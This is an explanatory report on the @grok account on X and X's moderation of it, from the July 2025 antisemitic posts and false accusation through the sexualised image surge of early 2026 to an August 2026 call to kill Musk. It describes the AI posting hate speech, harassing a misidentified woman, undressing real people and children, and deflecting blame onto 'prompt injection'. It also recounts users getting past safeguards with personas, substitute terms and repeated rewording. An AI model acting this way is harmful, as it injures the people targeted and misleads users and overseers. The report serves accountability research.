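# When a platform's own AI agent breaks that platform's content rules

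## How platform-run AI accounts post, and the moderation system they post into

A platform-run AI account is a social media account whose posts are generated by an AI model and which is controlled by the platform's owner or a company under the same ownership. The best-known is @grok on X (formerly Twitter). It shares its name with Grok, a family of AI models from Elon Musk's company xAI, and one of those models generates its posts. X wrote its rules on hate speech, harassment and sexual images with human users in mind, and posts from @grok have broken them. People disagree about who should answer for such posts and whose rules bind the account. Much of that disagreement depends on how the account works and who owns it.

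The term "platform-run AI account" excludes private chatbots. When someone uses Meta AI inside Instagram, only they can see the answer, and it stays out of the public feed unless they copy it there. The term also excludes bots run by outsiders. AskPerplexity answers questions on X much as @grok does, but it belongs to the search company Perplexity, so if it posts abuse, X can deal with Perplexity as it would with any other account holder.

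Meta has come closest to copying the Grok arrangement. In May 2026 it began a test on Threads in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Users there can tag an official account, @meta.ai, and get a public reply, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that the account also publishes its own posts. Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, has a bot that comments under users' posts. Meta's earlier AI characters were invented personalities with their own Instagram and Facebook profiles. Snapchat's My AI answers mostly in private chats, so most of its output falls outside the definition.

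### From a tag to a published reply

X users have been able to question Grok publicly by tagging it in posts since early March 2025, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. Before that, they could only question it in private. For example, one person posts a claim and a second person, the prompting user, replies, "@grok is this true?" A few minutes later, @grok posts a public reply in the same thread.

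The tag works because @grok is technically a normal X account. According to Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026), a troubleshooting guide from a small tech site, this also means that users with protected accounts get no reply, because only approved followers can see their posts and @grok does not follow ordinary users.

X could first filter the requests themselves by refusing certain words, capping the number of requests, or restricting who may ask for what. It already partly restricts who may ask, since Roboin lists image requests from free accounts among those that go unanswered. Neither word filters nor access limits are very strong. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an audit by Lefkowitz of 43 incidents in which users had @grok sexualise a specific person. Lefkowitz identified the substitute terms that users had adopted to evade safeguards,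 and argued that the paywall made money from the image feature without dealing with the risk.

The model usually needs more than the request to produce an answer. "Is this true?" means nothing without the post above it, so the system has to collect some of the thread and pass it to the model as context. Fontana and colleagues divide each exchange into a context post, a tagging post and a public reply, and they stress that the harm often lies in the relation between the three. A user may supply a picture of a person and one of a costume and ask for a swap, in words that would pass any word filter. A filter at this second point would have to examine the images and the thread together. It could, for instance, keep photographs of real people away from the image generator, but that would also stop people from turning their own holiday pictures into cartoons.

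The model then processes the thread and the request along with its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator supplies before any user's words arrive. The operator is the company that runs the model, here xAI. The company publishes a collection of prompts for the @grok account on its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is now named SpaceXAI. The published version has not always matched the live one. In July 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that a line the company blamed for a run of bad posts appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts, and that staff were updating the collection by hand.

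Two safeguards apply at this stage: the training that makes a model decline some requests, and the system prompt, which can rule out topics or tones. Users can get around both. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving @grok between March and October 2025. They found that users got past the model's safeguards by asking for a persona or setting a tone for the model to match, without any technical tricks.

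It is safe to infer from the speed and volume of Grok's replies that no employee reads them before they appear on X. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports a median delay of 2.68 minutes between request and reply. Fontana and colleagues set up ten accounts to monitor @grok's replies and collected about 60,000 conversations a day, which was only a sample. A few minutes is enough time for an automated check. A second model could score the finished text or image, block the worst, and hold doubtful cases for a person to review. This is probably the most useful place for a filter, because it checks the actual output, however the user obtained it. It would also slow replies and wrongly block some of them.

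The lack of a gap between making and publishing matters a good deal for images. Fontana and colleagues describe the older way of producing a fake sexual image of a real person as four acts: finding a tool, obtaining photographs of that person, generating the picture in private, and posting it. Each act took some effort and gave someone a chance to intervene or the maker a chance to reconsider. With @grok, the tool is inside the platform, the photograph is often already there, and generating the picture also publishes it.

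### What people use Grok for, and how far its replies travel

The best usage figures come from Bobek and colleagues, who randomly sampled 169,137 pairs of requests to Grok and its replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025. Users made 79.8% of the requests as replies inside existing threads, and 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once in the sample. Just over half of requests (54.4%) sought facts or context, with 36.6% asking for information and 17.8% asking Grok to check a claim. Debate accounted for 12.5%, humour for 9.9% and harassment for 0.4%. An AI model sorted the requests by purpose and agreed only moderately well with human annotators, so the percentages for each purpose are rough, especially the smaller ones.

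These figures cover the account's first three months, before xAI rolled out image editing in December 2025. In Fontana and colleagues' later sample, from February and March 2026, @grok produced an image in 51,477 of about 2 million conversations, or 2.5%. Overall use has also grown. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing to sell shares to the public, lists 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier. That count includes the separate Grok app and website, so the number who tag the account in public must be smaller.

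The median reply in the 2025 sample got 44 impressions (an impression is one display of a post on someone's screen) and no likes, reposts or replies. This median does not show that a bad post from @grok is a small matter, because it doesn't measure how far the most-viewed replies spread. Half the replies got 44 impressions or fewer, and the median would be the same whether the most-viewed reply had 400 impressions or 40 million. If 99,999 replies got 44 impressions each and one got 5 million, the median would be 44, but the one popular reply would have more impressions than all the others combined.

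Real data also suggest that a few Grok replies get very many likes. Migliarini and colleagues found a mean of 38.8 likes per reply. If half of all replies get none, the other half must average nearly 80, most likely because a few are very popular. The comparison is loose because the two teams sampled differently (the @GROKSET team dropped threads with only one post). Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates technology for families, also warned in its risk assessment that what Grok generates can go viral because it has its own X account.

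Reach is also a poor measure of harm to a target. Forty-four views may be enough to harm someone if the reply sits directly under their own photograph, where friends and colleagues will find it.

### Who owns X and xAI

Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for about $44 billion and renamed it X. He set up xAI separately in 2023. When @grok began answering public posts in March 2025, Musk controlled both the platform and the account's operator, but they were separate companies. xAI acquired X in an all-share deal that took effect on 28 March 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI acquires X at $33B valuation* (2025) reports that Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting X's debt.

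xAI and X Corp. remained legally separate companies after the merger. In a consumer FAQ dated 12 May 2025, six weeks after the deal, xAI (2025) still described itself as "a separate company from X Corp." and sent people who used Grok on X to X's help centre. Someone with a complaint about a @grok post could reasonably have been unsure which company to contact.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired xAI, and X with it, effective 2 February 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported the purchase the same day. The SpaceX filing places Grok and X in a single business segment and describes both acquisitions as deals between companies under common control. It also projects that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the shareholder votes after the share sale. The legal entities have changed, but Musk has had final authority over both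 the platform and the model throughout.

### How moderation works for a human account

Large platforms handle rule-breaking by ordinary users in a fairly standard order. Someone reports a post, a reviewer compares it with the rules, and the platform removes or labels it, notifies the author, suspends the account if the breach is serious or repeated, and hears any appeal. Each step rests on the assumption that the author is a person separate from the company.

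Users on X can also mute or block an account themselves, or hide a reply, which X's help pages say moves it to a separate page without deleting it. These tools rest on the assumption that the platform has no interest in whether one user listens to another. Meta dropped that neutrality for its own account, @meta.ai. Threads users in the test countries can mute the account or hide its replies, but they cannot block it, and Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot* reported more than a million posts on the subject. Bluesky, a smaller network, does let users block its planned AI assistant, and the assistant's account quickly became the second most blocked on the platform, after the US vice president's.

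When someone reports a post by @grok, the complaint goes to the corporate group that produced the post. Whom the complaint concerns is also unclear, because the account published the post but a user usually prompted it. This conflict of interest may not explain every unanswered report, since the system works badly for human accounts too. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit by Qiwei and others, published in 2024, in which reports to X about non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright reports about the same kind of material led to fast removals.

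Software, a human moderator, or both in turn then review the post. The reviewer often has to judge what the author meant, such as whether a slur was an attack or a quotation. This assumes that the author had intentions and that the reviewer has no stake in the answer. When the platform runs the account, the reviewer's employer also wrote the instructions for the model that produced the post.

If a post breaks the rules, the platform takes it down, limits its spread or labels it. X relies heavily on Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write and that become public once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Among posts that users had asked Grok about, Bobek and colleagues found a median of 21 hours before the first such note appeared. Removal is sensible when a person wrote the post, because that person would have to decide to write it again. Deleting a reply from @grok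 doesn't change the model or its system prompt, so the next user who makes the same request may well get much the same result.

The platform then tells the author what it did and which rule it applied. This notice is useful only if the recipient can learn from it or dispute it. If the notice were sent to @grok, the company that wrote it would also receive it. The user who prompted the post does not hold the account, so they have no obvious place in the procedure, and neither does the post's target.

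Suspension is meant to punish a user, who loses an audience and perhaps an income, and to deter others from breaking the rules. When X suspends @grok, it switches off a feature of its own service, so any loss falls on the company and the people who were using that feature. An appeal lets a suspended user argue that the platform was wrong, and it requires two sides with different interests. X could reverse a decision about @grok whenever it liked, without an appeal.

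## What Grok posted on X, and what X did about it

When @grok broke X's rules, X visibly took few of the ordinary steps of moderation. X or xAI deleted some posts, switched off some features, put one feature behind a paywall and once suspended the account without an official explanation. The companies rarely named the rule that a post had broken, so matching posts to rules takes some judgement. The most relevant X policies prohibit attacks on people over their race, ethnicity or religion (hateful conduct), threats and calls for violence (violent speech), targeted harassment, non-consensual nudity, and child sexual exploitation.

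### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In May 2025, @grok had already posted Holocaust denial and repeatedly raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". By Tuesday 8 July, Grok's X account was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character from the video game Wolfenstein. In one widely viewed thread, it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account as hers, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas. NPR found what looked like the same video on TikTok from 2021, and the tagged account seemed to have no connection with her. Grok then pointed to that account's surname, Steinberg, and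 posted stereotypes about Jews when people asked what it meant. When one user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with "this problem", it answered Adolf Hitler.

Neo-Nazi accounts got @grok to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reported that @grok also posted instructions for harming Will Stancil, a policy researcher in Minnesota. Most of this clearly falls under X's policies on hateful conduct and violent speech. The false identification looks more like harassment. CBS News found that @grok several times admitted it had the wrong person and then repeated the accusation, sometimes in the same conversation.

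xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025) dates the start of the problem to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled the account's replies at about 3:13 p.m. The update ran for about 16 hours, including at least three after staff had noticed the problem. The shutdown may have been incomplete at first, since NPR saw text replies stop that afternoon while the account kept producing images for a while.

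xAI's first public statement appeared on the @grok account itself. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) carries a timestamp equivalent to 6:08 p.m. Pacific, so the statement came no later than three hours after the shutdown. In it xAI promised to remove the posts and added that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like a filter on finished replies, but the steps that xAI listed later that week were different. It had deleted the faulty instructions, retested the system on threads that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It did not describe any filter on individual replies.

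Late on Friday 11 July, three days after the shutdown, xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and promised to publish the account's new system prompt, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. The statement is long and almost entirely about software. In it, xAI does not say how many posts it deleted, name any X rule that they broke, or mention Stancil or the owner of the account that @grok had wrongly tagged.

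xAI, Grok's operator, handled nearly all of the public response. It disabled Grok's replies and apologised for them, and according to Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025), it also deleted posts. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced her resignation on 9 July without saying whether it was related to the posts.

@grok was replying again around the time of the apology. On 15 July xAI explained why its new model, Grok 4, was still giving "MechaHitler" as its surname when people asked. According to the company's statement, which Willison reproduced, the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the jokes about the week before.

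### Court orders in Turkey

The July posts also included insults in Turkish against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and the Prophet Muhammad. On 9 July a court in Ankara ordered 50 posts from the @grok account blocked. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) described this as the country's first ban on content from an AI tool. X removed some of the 50 posts worldwide and blocked others only in Turkey, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*.

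Prosecutors had also obtained a broader order against Grok as a whole, but Grok stayed available. bianet, a Turkish news site, asked at the time whether anyone could block Grok without blocking X. In September 2025 a court went further and ordered a block on the entire @grok account, citing national security and public order. *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported on 11 September that X had not applied that order either. Even with the account blocked, people in Turkey could still have used the private chatbot inside X.

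The Turkish orders are weak evidence that @grok broke X's own rules, because insulting the president is a serious crime in Turkey, while X's rules let users insult politicians. The orders have also covered much more than vulgar abuse. In another case, an Istanbul magistrate blocked Grok-generated posts together with news coverage of alleged stock market manipulation involving a deputy minister, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. Still, unlike xAI's apology, the July order produced a definite count of posts and a public account of what happened to them.

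### The suspension of 11 August 2025

On Monday 11 August, X suspended @grok for about 20 minutes. When the account came back, it had an explicit video pinned in its replies and briefly lacked its verification badge, according to *Why Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X* (Amin, 2025).

X gave no official explanation for the suspension, and its press team did not immediately respond to The Hill. When users asked, @grok generated several explanations, including one that its posts accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza had broken the hateful conduct rules. Musk dismissed this, calling the suspension "just a dumb error" and saying "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025).

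It is unclear which rule, if any, X was enforcing. Musk's remark would equally fit an automatic suspension after many user reports, an employee's mistake, or a deliberate decision that someone more senior overturned. The month before, when @grok was praising Hitler, the account had stayed up, and xAI had used it to publish statements.

### The sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026

Soon after image editing arrived in December 2025, users were asking @grok to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, published one of the first measurements of the account's images in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). It collected about 20,000 of the images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% included people in minimal attire, 81% of whom appeared to be women.

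On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that @grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January. That was about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. Most of the AI Forensics sample dates from before this surge. If that sample is representative, Musk's post greatly increased a use of the tool that was already common.

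The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images @grok generated comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that @grok had generated over 11 days, starting on 29 December. An AI model classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, of which 101 (0.5% of the sample) appeared to show children. CCDH scaled these shares up to the full total and estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

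These figures are less exact than they look. The sampling error for the three million is small, about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Sorting errors add to this. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reported that the model had an F1 score of 95%, which falls when a model flags the wrong images or misses the right ones. CCDH's researchers also checked by hand every image the model had flagged as showing a child. That should have removed most false alarms from the count of 101, but it would not have found children the model had missed.

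The definition of "sexualised" matters more than either kind of error. CCDH counted photorealistic images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as images showing sexual poses or sexual fluids. It did not look at the requests behind the images, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out. The count would therefore include a swimsuit image of an invented woman, or one that an adult made of herself. This means the three million is not an estimate of non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), which is AI-made sexualised images of a real person who did not agree to them. The number of NSII images is almost certainly lower, but CCDH's data cannot show by how much. This objection is much weaker for the figure for children, who cannot consent to such images.

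Conger and colleagues made a separate, more cautious estimate. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and one to classify whether the image was sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the account's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. They did not count images of men or children, which explains part of the gap between the two estimates. Neither group had figures from X, which did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

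The people in the images included singers, actresses and Sweden's deputy prime minister, as well as ordinary users. One woman replied on 5 January, "Immediately delete this". From about 7 January, according to a timeline by Futurism (2026), users also had @grok put women, including a Jewish Holocaust survivor, in bikinis with swastikas on them.

Sexualised images of children break X's rule on child sexual exploitation, and the swastika images appear to break its rules on hateful conduct. Whether bikini edits of adults break the rules is less clear, because a person in a bikini is not nude. But in mid-January X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and "unwanted sexual content", a term broad enough to cover a bikini edit that the woman pictured did not want.

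### X's measures against the images

X began by warning users. On Saturday 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Not Kidding'* (2026). X's safety team issued a similar warning that day, listing removal, account suspensions and possible legal consequences. The team did not apologize for how Grok worked, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM [child sexual abuse material]; no fixes announced* (2026) noted. The warnings did not change what @grok would produce. They also covered only illegal content, and in many countries a bikini edit of an adult may not have been illegal.

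X's second measure, on 9 January (8 January in the New York Times's account), was to restrict image generation through @grok to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that this paywall cut the number of images significantly. But subscribers could still have the account undress people. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, contrasted the paywall with the obvious alternative of taking the tool offline until it was fixed. In July, xAI had done much the same with text replies within a day.

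On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the @grok account from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" for all users, including subscribers, the German broadcaster DW reported. X also began to block some image generation based on the user's location. These technical restrictions came two weeks after the surge began and almost three weeks after the first images in the AI Forensics sample.

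The restrictions partly worked. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the edits were still possible. About a week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that @grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website, which the new limits did not cover, continued to make sexual images in private.

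AI Forensics' follow-up study, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share of @grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The fall came about two weeks too late for most of the people in the images. The study does not establish the cause. Those dates include the day before X announced its restrictions, so X may have introduced some of them early, or the paywall may have changed who used the tool as well as how many people did.

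X was slower to remove the existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, including an edit of a child's "before-school selfie". CCDH also found that after a post was deleted, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open it. X said it did not tolerate such images at all, yet its own group's account had posted them. X could have looked for them without waiting for user reports by searching everything @grok had posted.

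The legal consequences continued through 2026. In July xAI sued a user over abuse images made with Grok while it was being sued over the same problem, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the UK regulator's investigation of X was still open in October. On 1 December MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that the state had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX. New Mexico alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. If the state can prove that they ignored warnings, it will be much harder to attribute the two-week delay in January to surprise.

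### Racist posts in March 2026 and threats against Musk in August

In early March 2026, asking @grok for racist and vulgar posts became a trend among UK users. A Sky News analysis, described in Greenberg's *Grok Generating Vulgar Posts and Targeting UK Football in New Trend*, found that the racist remarks were directed particularly at Muslims and Hindus. The account also posted false claims about British football. One vulgar post was about the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool supporters.

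The remarks about Muslims and Hindus fall under X's hateful conduct policy. It is less clear whether the Hillsborough post does, because supporters of a football club are not a protected group. According to the British radio station LBC, @grok made a similar argument when users complained, replying that the post was not hate speech under UK law and that someone had asked for "vulgar football banter". This was awkward for X, whose safety teams were looking into the account's posts while the account publicly defended one of them.

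Sky News reported on 8 March that those teams were investigating "urgently". X and xAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (*X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports*, 2026). X does not seem to have published any findings, so it is unclear whether the investigation led to deletions, a change to the model or nothing. It is also unclear what happened to the action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts" that xAI had announced eight months earlier. A working filter of that kind should have stopped at least the cruder posts.

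In August 2026, @grok falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and then posted a call to kill him. The account attributed its posts to prompt injection, text that manipulates a model into following someone else's instructions, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). A call to kill a named person breaks the violent speech policy on any reading. Yet InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Futurism's reporting, mentions no action by X or xAI and cites no explanation except @grok's.

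| Episode | Measure | Delay | What remained undone or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | xAI disabled replies and deleted posts | About 16 hours after the update; at least 3 hours after staff noticed | Number of deletions; the rule broken; the promised hate speech filter |
| | xAI apologised | 3 days after the shutdown | Any mention of the people whom @grok had targeted |
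| Turkish order, 9 July 2025 | X removed or geoblocked 50 posts | Order came the day after the shutdown; date of X's action unclear | X did not apply the broader order against Grok |
| Suspension, 11 August 2025 | X restored the account | About 20 minutes | The reason for the suspension |
| Sexualised images, from late December 2025 | Warning to users | 3 days after the surge began | No change to the tool |
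| | Limit to paying subscribers | 8–9 days | Subscribers could still undress people |
| | Technical restrictions | 14 days | Separate app and website not covered; some images of children still online on 15 January |
| Racist posts, March 2026 | X investigated | Unclear | The outcome |
| False accusation and call to kill Musk, August 2026 | None reported | – | Any explanation from X or xAI |

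## The view that the user who prompted the post is responsible

When X warned users about the sexualised images in January 2026, it held the people who prompted them responsible. Its safety team wrote that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", Ars Technica reported. On this view, getting @grok to post an illegal picture is the same as making the picture in an image editor and posting it.

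People who hold this view tend to compare Grok to a tool. An X user called DogeDesigner wrote, "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Musk replied with his own version of the warning, and X's safety team then quoted him, according to *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). On 14 January Musk added that Grok generates images "only according to user requests" and is programmed to refuse illegal ones, the Deccan Herald reported. By July xAI had made the same comparison in a lawsuit against a man accused of making child abuse images with Grok. Its complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's warning and calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026).

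The user can be responsible without being solely responsible. Taken literally, the safety team's sentence means only that users who prompt such posts will face consequences. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, took it to imply that all the responsibility is the users'. The company has come close to saying so in court. In November 2026 SpaceXSI, xAI's current name, denied liability in a British lawmaker's suit over fake images of her, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

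### Why blame the person who asked

The best argument for the view is that the user supplies the intent. When someone replies to a woman's photograph with "@grok put her in a bikini", that person, rather than anyone at xAI, has chosen the victim and wants to see her undressed.

In the UK, it has been unlawful since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one (Ofcom, 2026). Because the law covers requests, a user can be liable whether or not typing a prompt counts as "creating" the image. The offence took effect after the January surge, though sharing such images without consent was already illegal. Ofcom described the offence in an update on its investigation into whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of these images, so a user and a platform can both be held responsible for the same image.

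Deterrence is another reason to penalize users. The threat of losing an account or going to prison can deter a person, but suspending @grok does not change how it behaves. Requests to @grok are also public and carry an account name, which should make them easier to trace than the use of a private "nudify" app. X's paywall may have made tracing slightly easier, since Fortune (2026) noted that paying subscribers have card details on file, which X could in theory use to identify them.

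Supporters can also point out that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose tool. The editing feature that undresses a stranger can also put someone's dog in a spacesuit, and a company held responsible for every misuse might block many harmless uses. Some people who don't admire Musk share this worry. When xAI sued to block Minnesota's law against nudify apps, Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) showed little sympathy for the company but still said the law was not narrowly tailored.

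However, the point about foresight is a weak defence of the January images. Tech Brew notes that xAI had released a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and video in August 2025. A company that sells a feature for making sexual pictures can foresee that some users will want such pictures of people they know.

### What users agree to

X also has a contractual argument. On 16 December 2025, before the surge began, it announced new terms of service that would take effect on 15 January 2026. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as a clarification, meant to "better reflect" that users are responsible for what they post and create, including prompts and outputs. The new wording wasn't in force for most of the images, because it took effect the day after X announced its technical restrictions on the image tool.

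In May 2026, X's terms of service made users responsible for any content that they create, post or "otherwise utilize", including prompts and outputs, according to *User Responsibility for All Content Including AI Outputs*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such terms. It is unclear how much of @grok's output this covers. The clause could make a user responsible for everything @grok posts in reply to them, or only for output that they themselves created, posted or used. On the narrower reading, it would be odd to say that someone "created" an insult they never asked for. From 9 October 2026, X extended the user's responsibility to features that act autonomously on their behalf, according to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026).

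xAI's own terms are blunter. The October 2026 version, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), counts a user's input and Grok's output together as "User Content" and states, "We are not responsible for User Content". Users accept liability for it and agree to cover the company's losses from claims that arise out of their use. The same document warns that output may be offensive or wrong about real people, and that it does not represent the company's views. A separate policy, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), forbids users to undress real people, portray them in a false light or trick the model into ignoring its safeguards.

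But xAI's terms of service exclude Grok on X, where X's terms apply instead. So xAI's clearest statement that the user is liable does not cover the Grok account that posts publicly there.

Courts may not enforce these terms in full. A California judge ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That dispute was about where users could sue, but a user could also argue that they never properly agreed to the clauses on output. In another case against xAI, the plaintiffs point out that one of them opened his account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions. The internet law expert Eric Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent on this issue".

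A larger problem is that X's contract with a prompting user cannot take away the rights of the person pictured, who had no part in the request. But if she has an X account, the company may use its terms against her too. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over sexualised Grok images of herself. Musk's company countersued almost immediately, arguing that she had broken the terms by not suing in Texas, Fortune (2026) reported.

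### Three kinds of post

The view is strongest when the user asked for the image. Even then, prompting isn't exactly like uploading, because someone who uploads a picture has already seen it, while a user who prompts sees the result no sooner than anyone else. If someone asks @grok to put a friend on a beach and the model also removes most of her clothes, the user didn't ask for the undressing. But few of the people who used @grok to undress women in January could say this, because they had asked it to do that.

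This view works badly when a neutral question gets an abusive answer. For a short time in 2025, Salvaggio recalls, Grok answered questions on nearly any topic with warnings about white genocide. The users had done no more than prompt a reply. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, not the users, and after the antisemitic posts that July it blamed a software update. The company seems to drop the comparison of Grok to a pen when the user is obviously innocent. This matters for ordinary use of the account, since more than half of the requests that Bobek and colleagues sampled sought facts or context.

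Many requests are somewhere in between. The user who asked @grok which twentieth-century figure would best deal with "this problem" did not mention Hitler, but the thread was full of antisemitic posts, so the question was hardly innocent. Other users set up a persona and let the model generate the abuse. It seems fair to hold these users responsible for the part of the result they were trying to get.

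The view fails completely for a false claim that nobody requested. A user who posts a screenshot and asks, "@grok who is this?" wants the right name. If @grok names the wrong woman and accuses her of something vile, as it did in July 2025, it misleads that user too. SpaceXSI tells users to check output for accuracy "before using or sharing" it. That is reasonable advice for the private app, but on X the reply is public before the user has read it. When an account publishes its own posts, as Meta's does on Threads, there may be no prompting user to blame.

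Users can be responsible for what they asked for or were plainly trying to get, but not for harmful material that came from the model, its instructions or a mistake.

### Whether the company could have refused

Critics of the view mostly object that it leaves out the company's role, even where the user is clearly guilty. Salvaggio points out that Photoshop, unlike Grok on X, does not publish what people make with it. Grok posts the images under the company's own account. The company could also have declined the request. Grok was already marking some images as not safe for work, so that viewers had to click to see them, and Salvaggio argues that the company could have used the same detection to block them.

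The events of mid-January support this objection. *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (CP24, 2026) cites researchers and CNN's own observations that the @grok account was responding differently to image requests by 14 January, about two weeks after the outcry began. The company could refuse many more of these requests without a scientific breakthrough.

Musk replies that no system refuses perfectly. *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) recounts that he attributed unexpected output to "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts and said the company fixes such bugs immediately. xAI's July lawsuit illustrates his point much better than the January images did. According to the complaint, the defendant opened several accounts under false identities, Grok refused his requests, and he kept altering them to get past the refusals.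 The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) observes that xAI does not claim Grok cannot make such images, only that a determined user defeated it.

If the allegations are true, most of the blame in that case belongs to the user. But in January a user only had to type "put her in a bikini". It seems reasonable to shift more of the blame from the company to the user the harder the user had to work to get the image. Total output still matters, though, because, as The Next Web adds, a system can refuse most attempts and still produce more of this material than any other.

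The reply about imperfect refusal also doesn't explain why @grok published the results. xAI could have had Grok send each picture privately to the person who asked for it. People could still have made abusive images, but anyone who wanted the target or the public to see one would have had to post it from their own account. X's comparison with uploading would then have been accurate.

### Action against prompting users

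If X believes that users who prompt a post are responsible for it, it should be punishing them, and there is some evidence that it has. On 2 January 2026, India's technology ministry ordered X to remove offending content and audit Grok. It also asked X to suspend or delete the accounts of users who broke the rules, according to Tech Policy Press. The government found that X's first reply, though long, lacked details of what X had removed. Later that month, The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (2026) reported that X had blocked about 3,500 items and permanently deleted more than 600 accounts.

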